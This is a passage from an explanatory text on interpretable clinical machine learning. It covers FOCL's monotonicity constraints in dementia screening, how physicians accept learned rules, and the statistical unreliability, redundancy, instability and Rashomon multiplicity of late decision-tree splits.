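1. Take one class, such as the normal patients, and find the single test that best separates them from the others. FOCL scores tests by information gain, much as a tree-learning program does.
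2. Add further tests one at a time until the rule no longer covers any patient from the other class.
3. Set aside the patients this rule explains and learn another rule from those who remain. Continue until nearly all are covered, then do the same for the other class.
4. Start a decision list that gives everyone the most common label. Add whichever rule improves accuracy most, and stop when no rule helps. FOCL may use only the first part of a rule if that works better.

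The constraint acts in the first two steps. The user declares a direction for each variable, and FOCL drops every test that contradicts that direction before scoring the rest. For error counts, it considers only "fewer than so many errors" when describing normal patients and only "more than so many errors" when describing impaired patients. For yes-or-no variables, the user states which answer may count towards which class. Pazzani and colleagues also declared that impairment becomes more likely with age and less likely with education.

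They compared the versions over 50 random divisions of the data, learning from 210 patients and testing on the other 105:

| Program | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| C4.5, as a tree | 86.7% |
| C4.5, as rules | 82.6% |
| FOCL, rules ordered by accuracy (without step 4) | 86.0% |
| FOCL, all steps | 90.6% |
| FOCL, all steps, with constraints | 90.7% |
| FOCL, all steps, with every constraint reversed | 88.1% |

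The constraints did not reduce accuracy. The average list contained 4.65 tests without them, of which 2.13 violated a constraint. Adding the constraints reduced the average to 4.30 tests and, by design, eliminated the violations.

In the last row of the table, the constraints were reversed, so FOCL could use an error only as a sign of health. Its lists were still right 88.1 per cent of the time, which is significantly worse than 90.6 per cent but better than the C4.5 tree, which could use any test. Perhaps one class was much more common than the other, so that a list could score well largely through its default label. On these data, a physician could not have told from accuracy alone whether a list was learned with the correct constraints or the reversed ones.

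Pazzani and colleagues give two reasons for the violations. One is chance, which matters most near the end of a rule, where few patients remain. The other is that several tests are often about equally informative, and the program takes the one with the highest score. They cite an earlier experiment in which Murphy and Pazzani searched for every decision tree that fitted the same 20 examples and found more than 25,000. When so many trees fit the data, a program can usually avoid the violations and still predict as well.

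### What the neurologists thought

Pazzani and colleagues tested whether the constraints mattered to physicians. They drew 16 random subsets of 200 patients and learned two lists from each, one with constraints and one without. They printed the 32 lists on separate sheets, shuffled them, and asked two neurologists to rate from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to follow each one in screening.

| | Mean without constraints | Mean with constraints |
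|---|---|---|
| Neurologist 1 | 3.25 | 5.56 |
| Neurologist 2 | 0.25 | 2.38 |

Both differences were highly significant, but the first neurologist had worked on the project for about a year and knew that it aimed to produce comprehensible rules. The second row is better evidence because the second neurologist had no connection with the project and did not know its purpose. It shows a gain of about the same size, though both mean scores were very low. A mean of 0.25 over 16 lists is a total of four points, so if the marks were whole numbers, at least 12 of the lists scored zero.

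The significance tests are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the 16 pairs of lists were far from independent. Two random subsets of 200 from the same 315 patients share about 127 patients. Testing more lists also would not show what other neurologists would think.

The researchers then checked what the ratings went with:

| Property of the list | Correlation, neurologist 1 | Correlation, neurologist 2 |
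|---|---|---|
| Number of violations | 0.433 | 0.623 |
| Number of tests | 0.208 | 0.020 |
| Number of rules | 0.278 | 0.011 |

The paper prints these correlations without signs, but the ratings show that the neurologists were less willing to follow lists with more violations. Violations account for about 19 per cent of the variation in the first neurologist's ratings and 39 per cent in the second's. Pazzani and colleagues say that size had some effect on one neurologist, but with 32 lists a correlation must reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant, and neither of that neurologist's correlations for size is that high. All the lists were short, so the study provides little evidence about rule length, which other experiments have tested more directly.

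Pazzani, Mani and Shankle published a follow-up in 2001, *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*, which used one data set on dementia again and another on the risk of intellectual disability, then called mental retardation. The constrained rules were at least as accurate as the unconstrained ones on both, and experts were on average more willing to use them. This makes it less likely that the first result was specific to dementia screening.

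Both studies measured acceptance, meaning what physicians said about a rule on paper. Neither followed a neurologist who used one of the lists with a patient. Physicians do say that reasons matter to them. In *Expectations of Intensive Care Physicians Regarding an AI-Based Decision Support System*, 163 of 171 respondents thought it important to understand the criteria behind a prediction about when to take a patient off a kidney machine.

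### The education rule

Pazzani and colleagues printed one of the constrained lists as an example:

| Step | Conditions | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 5 years of education, fewer than 2 mistakes recalling the address | Normal |
| 2 | Over 11 years of education, fewer than 2 errors saying the months backwards | Normal |
| 3 | Over 17 years of education | Normal |
| 4 | Everyone else | Impaired |

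Every condition counts in the expected direction, and so does the list as a whole, because making more mistakes can never change a patient's classification from impaired to normal. This list is much easier to accept than the first, though it may seem less acceptable after one tries it on a few patients.

The list classifies a retired professor with 20 years of education who makes five mistakes with the address and four with the months as normal, because the first two rules don't apply and the third does. It classifies a retired teacher with 16 years of education and the same answers as impaired. The third rule doesn't include any questions from the test. Earlier rules have already classified the highly educated people who did well, so the third applies only to those who made at least two errors on both tasks.

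The list has the opposite fault for patients with little education. It classifies anyone with five years or fewer as impaired, even after a perfect test, because each of its three rules requires more than five years.

Neither fault violates a constraint. Pazzani and colleagues declared that impairment becomes less likely with more education, and that is reasonable for patients in general. It may not be true of the patients who reach the third rule. Healthy people with a lot of education rarely make many errors on these questions, so when such a person does, it ought to be more worrying. Some invented figures show how the direction can reverse:

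| | 17 years of education or less | More than 17 years |
|---|---|---|
| Impaired, among all patients | 20% | 10% |
| Make many errors, among the impaired | 90% | 90% |
| Make many errors, among the healthy | 30% | 5% |
| Impaired, among those who make many errors | 43% | 67% |

The last row is calculated from the others. In the first column, 18 per cent of all patients are impaired and make many errors, and another 24 per cent make many errors but are healthy, so 43 per cent of the patients who make many errors are impaired (18 out of 42). In the second column the shares are 9 and 4.5 per cent, which gives 67 per cent. More education lowers the risk of impairment overall but raises it among people who make many errors. A constraint that a physician would readily approve can therefore be wrong for the group where a late rule applies.

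The rule probably got into the list because most people in the data with more than 17 years of education were healthy, including some who made errors, so a single condition was enough to label them correctly. It may also be the first part of a longer rule that FOCL cut short. The accuracy of the whole list is very weak evidence that this one rule is accurate. In *Medical Analysis of Automatically Induced Diagnostic Rules*, Janc, Kononenko and Pirnat (1989) had already argued from experiments in rheumatology that researchers should estimate the accuracy of each rule separately before anyone uses it in practice. For this rule, that would mean counting the highly educated patients with poor results and finding out how many of them had dementia.

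### How researchers measure plausibility now

Pazzani and colleagues counted violations and asked one question about willingness. Researchers have since divided plausibility into parts. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, drew up 14 items for judging the explanations that accompany a computer's medical prediction (XAI stands for explainable AI). Clinicians rate three of the items on four-point scales:

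- Domain relevance is whether the explanation has to do with the clinical task, from "very irrelevant" to "very relevant".
- Coherence is whether it fits background knowledge, expert beliefs and clinical consensus.
- Actionability is whether it helps a clinician decide what to do. A long stay in hospital predicts that a patient will get worse, for example, but nobody can act on it.

Brankovic and colleagues advise against adding the three ratings into one score, since they measure different things, and recommend asking several experts because clinicians reason differently. Their checklist includes correctness and causal validity as items separate from the clinical ratings. This separation is probably its most useful feature, because an explanation can get the top score on all three ratings and still be wrong.

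Ratings of the education rule would depend on how carefully clinicians read it. Education is relevant to a test of memory and attention, so a clinician who checks only the rule's direction would call it coherent, while one who works out which patients reach it would not. Only a check against patients' actual diagnoses could resolve the disagreement.

Another approach is to compare a model with an existing protocol. Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols*, did this for diabetes, using data on 768 women and two rules drawn from public guidelines. A woman with a body mass index of at least 30 and a blood glucose of at least 126 is likely to develop diabetes, and one with an index of 25 or less and a glucose of 100 or less is not. Their first measure is

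relative accuracy = patients whom both the protocol and the model get right / patients whom the protocol gets right

The reasoning is that a hospital will not forgive a new model for mistakes that the old rules would have avoided. The measure ignores every patient whom the protocol gets wrong or says nothing about, as Sirocchi and colleagues point out, so it needs other measures beside it. Suppose there are 100 patients and the protocol is right about 50:

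| | Right among those 50 | Right among the other 50 | Accuracy | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 20 | 70% | 100% |
| Model B | 47 | 38 | 85% | 94% |

Model A agrees better with established practice, and model B is right about 15 more patients.

Sirocchi and colleagues' second measure, explanation similarity, compares the rules themselves. It divides each variable into intervals at every threshold used by either set of rules. For each patient, it takes the rule that applies from each set and marks the intervals that satisfy it. The score is the overlap between the two sets of marks, averaged over all patients. If the protocol requires a glucose of at least 126 and a learned rule requires at least 140, they differ only between 126 and 140. Sirocchi and colleagues trained one neural network on the data alone and another that gave extra weight to patients whom the protocol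 had classified correctly. The two were about equally accurate, but the second scored higher on both new measures, which is roughly what it was trained to do.

Measures of this kind can define success as agreement. *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems* describes triage rules written by language models and defines their accuracy as the share of patients for whom they gave the same answer as the clinic's existing rules. A new rule that corrected a mistake in the old ones would therefore be scored as less accurate. A score for agreement with guidelines may also measure very little. In *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*, one such score barely varied between patients, and its developers write that it is not a validated measure of adherence.

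Researchers have recently asked clinicians directly, with mixed results. In *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025), three clinicians and two senior medical students reviewed a program that chooses which diagnostic test to do next. They found its choices and the resulting changes in risk reasonable in 94.5 per cent of 450 judgments, though these came from five people judging the same 90 decisions. Several clinicians said the program reasoned much as they do, as physicians in Ljubljana had said of naive Bayes. *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (2026) has a stricter design in one respect, because the two internists who rated 40 learned diagnostic items did not know at what stage of the program's learning each had arisen. They marked correctness, actionability and generality separately.

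*Towards Model-informed Precision Dosing with Expert-in-the-loop Machine Learning* (2021) used a tree to predict how patients respond to a drug for anaemia, and nephrologists had a more mixed opinion of its rules. They confirmed that some rules, such as those based on whether the patient had received an iron injection, were what they would expect, but they found a few others questionable. The tree also predicted slightly less well than nephrologists could.

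The strongest objections came from physicians in *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, who reviewed designs for software that advises on mechanical ventilation. They unanimously wanted to remove a design that explained the software's advice with simple rules. They feared that it made the software look simpler than it was, and that inexperienced staff would learn unvalidated rules from it. Two of them wrote of "false security". Part of this worry concerns rules that only approximate a more complicated model, so it doesn't apply when the tree itself makes the prediction. The worry about learning unvalidated rules applies just as much to trees, and it is greatest when the rules are easy to believe.

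### Does plausibility make a rule more likely to be true?

Usually it does, but often by less than it seems. Consider a split that is either real, meaning that it would hold in new patients, or an accident of the data. Agreement with medical knowledge changes the odds like this:

odds after = odds before × (chance that a real split agrees) / (chance that an accidental split agrees)

If agreement just means that a split points in the expected direction, it can at most roughly double the odds that the split is real, because real splits nearly always agree and accidental ones agree about half the time. If half of a tree's last splits are accidental, about a third of those that agree are accidental too.

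The evidence can also be much weaker than that. In the potassium example, a physician could have explained the result whichever way it had come out. An accidental split would then "agree" almost as often as a real one, so agreement would barely change the odds that the split was real. Agreement is also uninformative after a program has removed every violation, because all the remaining tests point the expected way, including any accidental ones. The constraints may still have improved the list by keeping out some accidental tests, but readers can't also count the resulting agreement as confirmation.

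This matters more now that programs can search for plausible rules on a large scale. In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026), a language model proposes rules that make clinical sense, and the system keeps those that pass statistical checks on patient data. One of the resulting checklists, for the risk of death in cystic fibrosis, gives a point for each of four findings: lung function below one threshold, lung function below a second threshold, a decline in lung function, and at least 15 days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital or 20 at home. All four sound right, as we would expect from the way they were proposed, so the support for them has to come from the patient data.

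A fair test of whether rules agree with medical knowledge asks physicians to judge them before seeing the outcomes. Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) did this in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* with 126 rules for predicting death in hospital, which a program had learned from 24,508 intensive-care cases. The program grows many trees, turns each path from root to leaf into a rule, and keeps the rules that help it predict. Fifteen clinicians saw each rule without its death rate and judged, in about 20 seconds, whether patients who fitted it were at higher or lower risk than average. When the researchers sorted the rules into five groups by the clinicians' estimates of risk, the actual death rate rose steadily from the lowest group to the highest, so the clinicians' judgments agreed with the data on average.

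The exceptions are more informative. Some rules picked out patients with the lowest possible score on a scale of consciousness, and far fewer of them died than the clinicians expected. Many of these patients had a breathing tube. Staff could not assess the responses of patients with a tube, and the database had recorded the lowest score for all of those patients. Among patients with very low scores, 28 per cent of those without a tube died, compared with 19 per cent of those with one.

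Another group of rules concerned a measure of how well oxygen passes into the blood. Clinicians took a high value as a good sign, but the rules linked it to a higher risk of death. The value was missing for 54 per cent of patients, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average, 332.6. The rules' thresholds, about 337 and 342, were just above that average, so in effect they separated patients with measured values from those with filled-in ones. Patients with measured values were much more likely to have a breathing tube. Above the threshold, 13 per cent of patients with a tube died, compared with 4.6 per cent of those without one.

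This variable was the most important for both predicting death and explaining the clinicians' answers. A physician who saw it at the top of a tree would probably have approved because oxygen matters, but the program was largely using it to detect a breathing tube. Physicians can therefore approve of a variable for a reason unrelated to how the program uses it.

In other cases the clinicians seem to have been wrong. They overestimated the danger of being over 80 for patients who were otherwise in fairly good condition, and underestimated the danger of high urea and high bilirubin. Pazzani and colleagues wrote that violations might lead to new insights if researchers tried to explain them. They were willing to tolerate violations that were necessary for accuracy, but removed them because none were necessary on their data. Their version of FOCL could not have led to such insights, however, because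 it excluded forbidden tests regardless of the evidence. They planned a softer version that would allow a violation when no permitted test was informative enough.

Gennatas and colleagues also tested how removing the rules that clinicians disputed affected predictions. They trained models on data from 2001 to 2008 and tested them on the same hospital's patients from the next four years. When the researchers dropped the most disputed rules, predictions improved for the later patients but got worse for patients from the original period. When they kept only the 53 rules on which the clinicians agreed best with the data, predictions for the later patients got worse again, so some of the 73 discarded rules were evidently both surprising and useful.

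## How reliable are the last splits?

The last splits are usually the least reliable part of a tree. The program chooses each one using data from a small group of patients, trying many candidates and keeping the one that looks best. Some last splits still reflect real differences between patients, and others don't change the prediction, but a printed tree doesn't show which are which.

### Small groups

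In the invented hospital, patients with high urea, preserved blood pressure and a potassium of 4.4 or less get a 25 per cent risk of death. That figure comes from 3 deaths among 12 patients. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of true risks that fit such a count reasonably well. For small groups statisticians often use Wilson's formula:

interval = (p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

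Here p is the observed share of deaths, n is the number of patients and z is 1.96. The four leaves come out like this:

| Leaf | Deaths | Stated risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urea 10 or less | 30 of 300 | 10% | 7% to 14% |
| High urea, pressure below 100 | 34 of 60 | 57% | 44% to 68% |
| High urea, pressure 100 or more, potassium above 4.4 | 13 of 28 | 46% | 30% to 64% |
| High urea, pressure 100 or more, potassium 4.4 or less | 3 of 12 | 25% | 9% to 53% |

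The true risk in the last leaf could be as low as that of patients with normal urea, or higher than the 46 per cent in the leaf beside it. If potassium were unrelated to death in this group, and a researcher had fixed the threshold of 4.4 in advance, a gap this wide would still occur about 30 per cent of the time.

The Gini figures show the same weakness. With two outcomes, they convert directly into the chi-squared statistic, a standard measure of whether two groups differ by more than chance would explain:

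chi-squared = patients in the group × gain / impurity before the split

For a useless variable with a threshold fixed in advance, chi-squared averages about 1 and exceeds 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time.

| Split | Patients | Gain within the group | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urea above 10 | 400 | 0.060 | 75 |
| Systolic pressure below 100 | 100 | 0.013 | 2.7 |
| Potassium above 4.4 | 40 | 0.019 | 1.6 |

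The urea split is beyond doubt. The blood pressure and potassium splits both miss the usual threshold. Few physicians would question the blood pressure split, because they already know that low blood pressure is dangerous in a severe infection, and these 100 patients add little to that knowledge. Nobody has comparable knowledge about a potassium of 4.4, so the only evidence for that split is its 40 patients.

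The problem grows with depth because each level of a tree has more splits than the level above, and each split is based on fewer patients. In a full tree of depth four, eight of the 15 splits are on the last level, where the program chooses each one using data from about an eighth of the patients.

### The best of many candidates

The figures above make the potassium split look more reliable than it is, because they are calculated as if the program had tested no other split. Suppose that 20 variables are unrelated to death among these 40 patients and independent of each other, and that the program tests each of them once at the 5 per cent level. The chance that none of them passes is 0.95^20, or 36 per cent, so the chance of at least one false finding is 64 per cent.

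Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that a useless measurement will pass by luck. A measurement with 40 different values offers 39 thresholds. Neighbouring thresholds produce nearly the same two groups, so the 39 amount to far fewer separate tests. But even if they amounted to only five, 20 useless measurements would amount to 100 tests. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^100, which is over 99 per cent.

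The potassium split would not pass even a single test at the 5 per cent level. On real records with 20 useless measurements, the program would almost always find a split that looked better. A real last split may therefore look much more convincing than the potassium one and still be due to chance.

Choosing the best candidate also exaggerates the difference between the leaves, because the program puts the threshold where the gap is widest, and part of that gap is due to chance. Among new patients, the risks of 25 and 46 per cent would probably both be closer to the group's average of 40. Wilson's interval doesn't account for this, since it assumes the group was defined before anyone looked at who died. The same exaggeration occurs at the root, but chance has much less effect among 400 patients.

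A single patient can also change the split in a small group. If one survivor in the 12-patient leaf had a potassium of 4.5, the gain from a split at 4.4 would drop from 0.019 to 0.012, and the algorithm might well split on another variable instead.

Kononenko recalls that the Ljubljana group found early on that the lower levels of ID3's trees were unreliable and that the program overrated variables with many values. Such a variable offers more ways to divide the patients, and some of those divisions fit by chance. Some leaves had no training patients. In Assistant, the group divided the gain by the logarithm of the number of values and switched to yes-or-no splits, which use up the patients more slowly.

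Pazzani and colleagues saw the same problem at the end of a rule. They listed some ordinary sources of error in dementia screening: a physician misdiagnoses a patient, someone records an answer wrongly, or a patient correctly guesses the day of the week. Among 300 patients, such errors mostly cancel out, but among a dozen, a single error can make a useless question look informative.

The recent *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection* includes one study devoted to decision trees. That study had 537 patients and 21 infections, only 5 of them in the group it labelled high-risk. Its two trees had AUCs of 0.85 and 0.92, measured on the same patients they had learned from. The reviewers called the estimates in the leaves "inherently unstable". A tree in another of the reviewed studies learned from about 81,000 catheter episodes and had an AUC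 of 0.79. The two studies differ in their patients and in how they define an infection, but the tree based on 21 infections is unlikely to be the better one. The reviewers also found that age cut-offs varied from 60 to 75 between models, and they advise confirming any data-derived threshold on other patients before clinical use.

### What pruning does about it

Pruning removes many accidental splits, but it can't distinguish them from real patterns that affect few patients. The CART penalty weighs each split by the share of all patients it applies to. A penalty large enough to remove the potassium split would remove it even if potassium truly separated patients with a 25 per cent risk from those with a 46 per cent risk in that group, because the group is only a tenth of the hospital's patients.

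Cross-validation doesn't help much in judging a particular split either, because it sets one penalty for the whole tree. Of the 80 patients held out each time, only about eight reach the potassium question, so that split barely affects the total error.

Pruning also keeps the same variable and threshold in each surviving split, and the risks in the leaves are still estimated from the patients used to choose the splits.

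Pazzani and colleagues called pruning "only a partial solution", and their figures support this. Before FOCL pruned its lists, an average of 12.1 of their 18.6 tests pointed in the wrong medical direction. Pruning removed most of these, but 2.1 of the remaining 4.7 tests still pointed the wrong way, about as many as if each direction had been chosen at random. Some of these tests may have been right for the patients who reached them, but we can't assume that a pruned list is free of tests that arose by chance.

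Designers must also decide how hard to prune. Assistant had a setting for the minimum number of patients a group must contain before the program may split it. Kononenko's group wanted a method without such a setting and took about ten more years to find a satisfactory one. This method keeps a subtree only if it gives a more compact description of the data than a single leaf does. Kononenko writes that even this method depends on the choice of encoding for the data and the tree.

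### Odd splits that are not accidents

A late split that puzzles a physician may reflect a real interaction, in which a variable matters only in a certain subgroup. The physician would probably find such a narrow pattern as strange as one that arose by chance.

Marshall (2001), in *The use of classification and regression trees in clinical epidemiology*, discusses a published tree for finding children at high risk of a hospital stay for asthma. The first split is on whether the child has been in hospital in the past six months. Among children who have not, one path to high risk requires asthma prescriptions from at least six physicians and at least nine urgent clinic visits. This combination may matter only for children without a recent hospital stay, as the tree suggests, but it may be just as important in the other children. The program chose splits separately in each branch, and the printed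 tree shows only the splits it chose.

Marshall thinks there is no way to test whether such interactions are real. That seems too pessimistic, because anyone with the records could look up the recently hospitalised children who also had many prescribers and many urgent visits. But a physician with only the printed tree can't do this.

A variable may also stand in for another one. Suppose the hospital had measured creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Potassium often rises then too. In a group of 40, a single patient on the wrong side of a threshold could decide which of the two enters the tree. If it is potassium, a physician may look for an explanation in its well-known effects on the heart, when the useful information is about the kidneys. The split would hold up in new patients as long as the two measurements kept rising together. It might fail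 at a hospital that routinely corrects potassium, because the correction would not repair the kidneys.

### Tests that make no difference

Some tests on a path are redundant: the patient would get the same prediction whatever the answer. Marshall found a clear case in a tree for finding people at high risk of undiagnosed diabetes. It has four paths to high risk, and he simplified them with elementary logic:

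| Path in the tree | What is enough |
|---|---|
| Over 45, obese | Over 45 and obese |
| Over 45, not obese, high blood pressure | Over 45 and high blood pressure |
| Over 45, not obese, normal blood pressure, glucose intolerance | Over 45 and glucose intolerance |
| 45 or under, obese, sedentary | Obese and sedentary |

The second path includes "not obese" only because the tree has already sent obese people over 45 down the first path. A physician who didn't notice this might think that not being obese is part of the reason for the high risk, and wonder why high blood pressure is especially dangerous in thin people. In another of Marshall's examples, a tree for tooth decay in children, five of the seven high-risk leaves are on one branch, and the condition that defines the branch is unnecessary for all five.

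*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) defines redundancy precisely. A subset of the tests along a path is sufficient if every patient who satisfies it gets the path's prediction, whatever the values of the other variables. The path is redundant if a sufficient subset leaves out one of the variables on the path.

They also proved that some redundancy is unavoidable. For example, a rule might refer anyone with symptom A, B or C. A tree for this rule has to test the symptoms in some order, so its longest path to a referral might be "no A, no B, but C". Only the last test on that path is needed, because symptom C alone is enough for a referral. Any tree that represents the rule exactly has a path like this, and with 20 symptoms the path would contain 19 unnecessary tests.

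Redundant tests are also common in practice. Izza and colleagues examined published trees from programs that search for the best small tree, and found that 55 to 75 per cent of the paths contained unnecessary tests. On one path, three of the five tests were unnecessary. In some larger trees, the unnecessary variables on a path outnumbered the necessary ones by more than seven to one. Izza and colleagues warn that in medicine such tests could distract a physician from the symptoms that matter.

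These counts apply to trees that predict a class, such as death or survival. In the invented hospital, both potassium leaves predict survival. The only leaf that predicts death requires a systolic pressure below 100, so a pressure of 100 or more is enough to predict survival. The urea and potassium tests on the paths to the two potassium leaves are therefore redundant. If the physician uses the stated risks of 25 and 46 per cent instead, all three tests are needed. Whether a test is redundant can thus depend on how the physician uses the tree.

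The possible explanations for a puzzling split lead to different expectations about new patients:

| Explanation | What the physician sees | What to expect in new patients |
|---|---|---|
| Accident of the data | A variable or threshold with no obvious reason | The difference shrinks or disappears |
| Real interaction | A variable that matters in one branch only | The difference holds in the same subgroup |
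| Stand-in | A relative of the variable one would expect | The difference holds while the two variables stay linked |
| Redundant test | A condition that seems to matter, sometimes in the wrong direction | The prediction is the same with or without it |

The potassium split would fit any row of the middle column.

### Marshall's case against trees

Marshall objects to more than redundant tests. He argues that most of a tree's problems come from its hierarchical form, and that better learning programs would therefore not remove them.

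Nearly every leaf therefore mixes good and bad signs. If each question has one answer that raises the risk and one that lowers it, only two leaves can be unmixed, the one with all the bad answers and the one with all the good ones. The leaf with 12 patients combines high urea, a bad sign, with preserved blood pressure, a good one. Marshall doubts that physicians can make sense of many such groups, or should believe in them. He quotes the clinical epidemiologist Alvan Feinstein, who wrote that the groups may have "no apparent biologic coherence".

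Trees are also a clumsy way to write down some simple rules. Marshall's example is a rule about low birth weight: the risk is high if the mother is under 18 and black, or if she smokes and drinks. The smallest tree for this has seven leaves. Such a tree might begin with age:

```
Under 18?
|
|-- Yes: black?
|   |
|   |-- Yes: HIGH RISK
|   |
|   |-- No: smokes?
|       |
|       |-- Yes: drinks?   Yes: HIGH RISK   No: low risk
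|       |
|       |-- No: low risk
|
|-- No: smokes?
    |
    |-- Yes: drinks?   Yes: HIGH RISK   No: low risk
    |
    |-- No: low risk
```

The questions about smoking and drinking appear in two branches, and in each the program has to find them using data from only some of the mothers. It may well find them in one branch and miss them in the other, and then the tree would suggest an interaction between age and smoking that doesn't exist. The last splits here are half of the true rule, so a program that pruned them as unreliable would remove that half. A rule with three such combinations of three conditions each apparently needs a tree with about 80 leaves.

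Marshall concludes that clinicians "may be misled into thinking the clusters have biologic meaning". His examples support this, but two of his assumptions are questionable. He prefers rules made up only of signs that raise the risk, because he assumes researchers usually know in advance whether a variable raises or lowers it. Such rules resemble the monotonicity constraints of Pazzani and colleagues and share their weakness, since a variable that raises the risk overall can lower it in a subgroup. He also assumed that nobody could examine all the possible trees, or even a sensible selection of them, which is no longer true for small trees. Marshall had developed a competing method himself, but by his own account it and ordinary regression generally predict about as well as trees do, so his objection to trees is mainly about how people interpret them.

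### Do the same splits come back?

If a split reflects something real, a program should tend to find it again in other patients of the same kind. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (Bertsimas and Digalakis, 2023) gives an example with data on sarcoma, a rare cancer of bone and soft tissue. The standard method produced a tree of depth four with five variables from half of the training data, but a tree of depth two with two variables from all of it, so a physician used to the first tree would have had to learn a new one.

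Stability can refer to a tree's predictions or to its structure. Two trees agree in their predictions if they put most patients in the same class, and in their structure if they use similar splits. They can agree in one way but not the other. Only structural agreement matters for understanding a tree. To measure it, Bertsimas and Digalakis treated each tree as a collection of paths, each described by its prediction and the range of values it allows for each variable. They matched the paths of the two trees as closely as possible and added up the differences. The order of the splits does not affect the score.

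The two sarcoma trees differed by 11 per cent of the greatest possible distance. This is a large difference, since trees whose thresholds were moved by half of a variable's range, on average, differed by only about 12.5 per cent.

They then learned many trees for each of six medical problems, resampling the patients and varying the settings, and counted how often each variable appeared in the first two levels. The table gives the most common variable in each position. The number of patients with the outcome is calculated from the sample sizes and rates they report.

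| Problem | Patients with the outcome | Root | Second level, left | Second level, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon treatment for severe bleeding | 3,130 | Pulse: 81% | Age: 24% | Coma score: 90% |
| Death after an injury to the spleen | 2,190 | Coma score: 100% | Brain injury: 70% | Age: 100% |
| Blood clot after vein treatment | 340 | Red cell volume: 60% | Platelets: 19% | No split: 60% |
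| Pacemaker after valve replacement | 330 | Conduction defect: 63% | Valve type: 44% | Pumping function: 20% |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 210 | Perimeter of cell nuclei: 39% | Concave points: 35% | Texture: 17% |
| Return of a sarcoma | 150 | Tumour grade: 47% | Tumour size: 59% | Tumour grade: 30% |

In most positions the second-level variable recurred less often than the root, but depth alone evidently doesn't make a split unstable. In the bleeding data, the split on the right recurred 90 per cent of the time, against 81 per cent for the root. Tumour size in the sarcoma data also recurred more often than the root, at 59 per cent against 47. In the spleen injury data, age appeared on the right in every tree.

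The number of patients with the outcome seems to matter a good deal. The two problems with thousands of such patients had the most stable roots, and the two with the fewest had the least stable. The blood-clot data cover 21,549 patients, more than twice as many as the bleeding data, but fewer than 2 per cent had a clot, and the root was the same in only 60 per cent of the trees. Six problems are too few to establish a rule, but we would expect this pattern.

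In the breast cancer data, the root is probably unstable partly because some variables can stand in for others. The 30 variables include the radius, perimeter and area of the same cell nuclei, so a program can swap one for another with almost no loss. The tree then looks unstable even though its medical content has hardly changed.

The table stops at the second level of trees that could be up to 12 levels deep, so these figures don't cover the last splits. The table also compares only which variables the trees split on, so two trees that split on age at 50 and at 75 would count as agreeing. And the resampled groups share many patients, which makes the trees look more stable than they would be at another hospital.

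### Many trees, one set of patients

Instability has a simple cause: many different trees often fit the same data about equally well. Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses give contradictory accounts of one murder. The Rashomon set contains all the models of a given kind whose accuracy is close to the best. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it by comparison with a reference model that predicts satisfactorily:

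a model belongs to the set if its error ≤ error of the reference model + ε

The choice of the tolerance, ε, matters a great deal. The tree for the invented hospital makes 72 errors in 400 patients, or 18 per cent. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the set would include a tree with no splits, which predicts survival for everyone and makes 80 errors, or 20 per cent.

The example also shows why the last splits in a tree are so easy to change. The potassium split corrects none of the 16 errors in its group. Any other split would leave at most 16, because each new leaf predicts the most common outcome among its patients. Any of the up to 780 candidate splits could therefore replace the potassium split without adding an error. Replacing the root affects all 400 patients and usually adds many more errors, unless another split divides the patients in nearly the same way.

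*Exploring the Decision Forest* (Murphy and Pazzani, 1994) reports more than 25,000 trees that each classified all 20 examples correctly. Many were very complex, but on average about 20 had five or fewer tests, so even a reader who insisted on a small tree with no errors would have had to choose among them. So many trees are to be expected with so few examples, but 20 patients is also a typical size for the groups near the bottom of a clinical tree.

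Counting the good trees is much harder with realistic data. Just 20 yes-or-no variables allow about 8.4 × 10^18 trees of depth four (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026, *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*). Programs that list the whole Rashomon set for small trees have existed since 2022, and *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) presents one that can be stopped early. However, the time and memory that exact methods need grow exponentially with tree depth and the number of variables.

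The PRAXIS program speeds up the search for the Rashomon set, the trees that fit almost as well as the best one, by accepting a small risk of missing some. For each possible split, it quickly builds a good tree on each side and adds up their errors and leaf penalties. If the total exceeds the limit for the set, it drops the split. Otherwise it repeats the procedure within each side. In tests, it found nearly all of the set and ran orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods. A physician could use the resulting list to see whether the other trees also use potassium or whether each has something different in its place.

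Resampling the patients, as in the stability study, is a poor substitute for listing the equally good trees. Heile and colleagues report that learning one tree from each of many resamples misses many of them. A greedy program may choose the same variable by a small margin in nearly every resample and never show that another would do almost as well. But a list of equally good trees for one group of patients doesn't show how the list would change with different patients. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), on predicting whether offenders will reoffend, treats variation among equally good models and variation in the training data as separate sources of arbitrary decisions. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) combines them by varying the depth of the trees, the measure used to choose splits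 and the random seed, and by learning from random subsamples a fifth the size of the training data.

The last split can considerably change an individual patient's stated risk. A patient in the 12-patient leaf has a stated risk of 25 per cent, which would be 40 per cent without the last split. A different last split could easily put the same patient in a leaf with a risk above 50 per cent, while barely changing the tree's overall accuracy. Researchers call such disagreement between equally accurate models predictive multiplicity.

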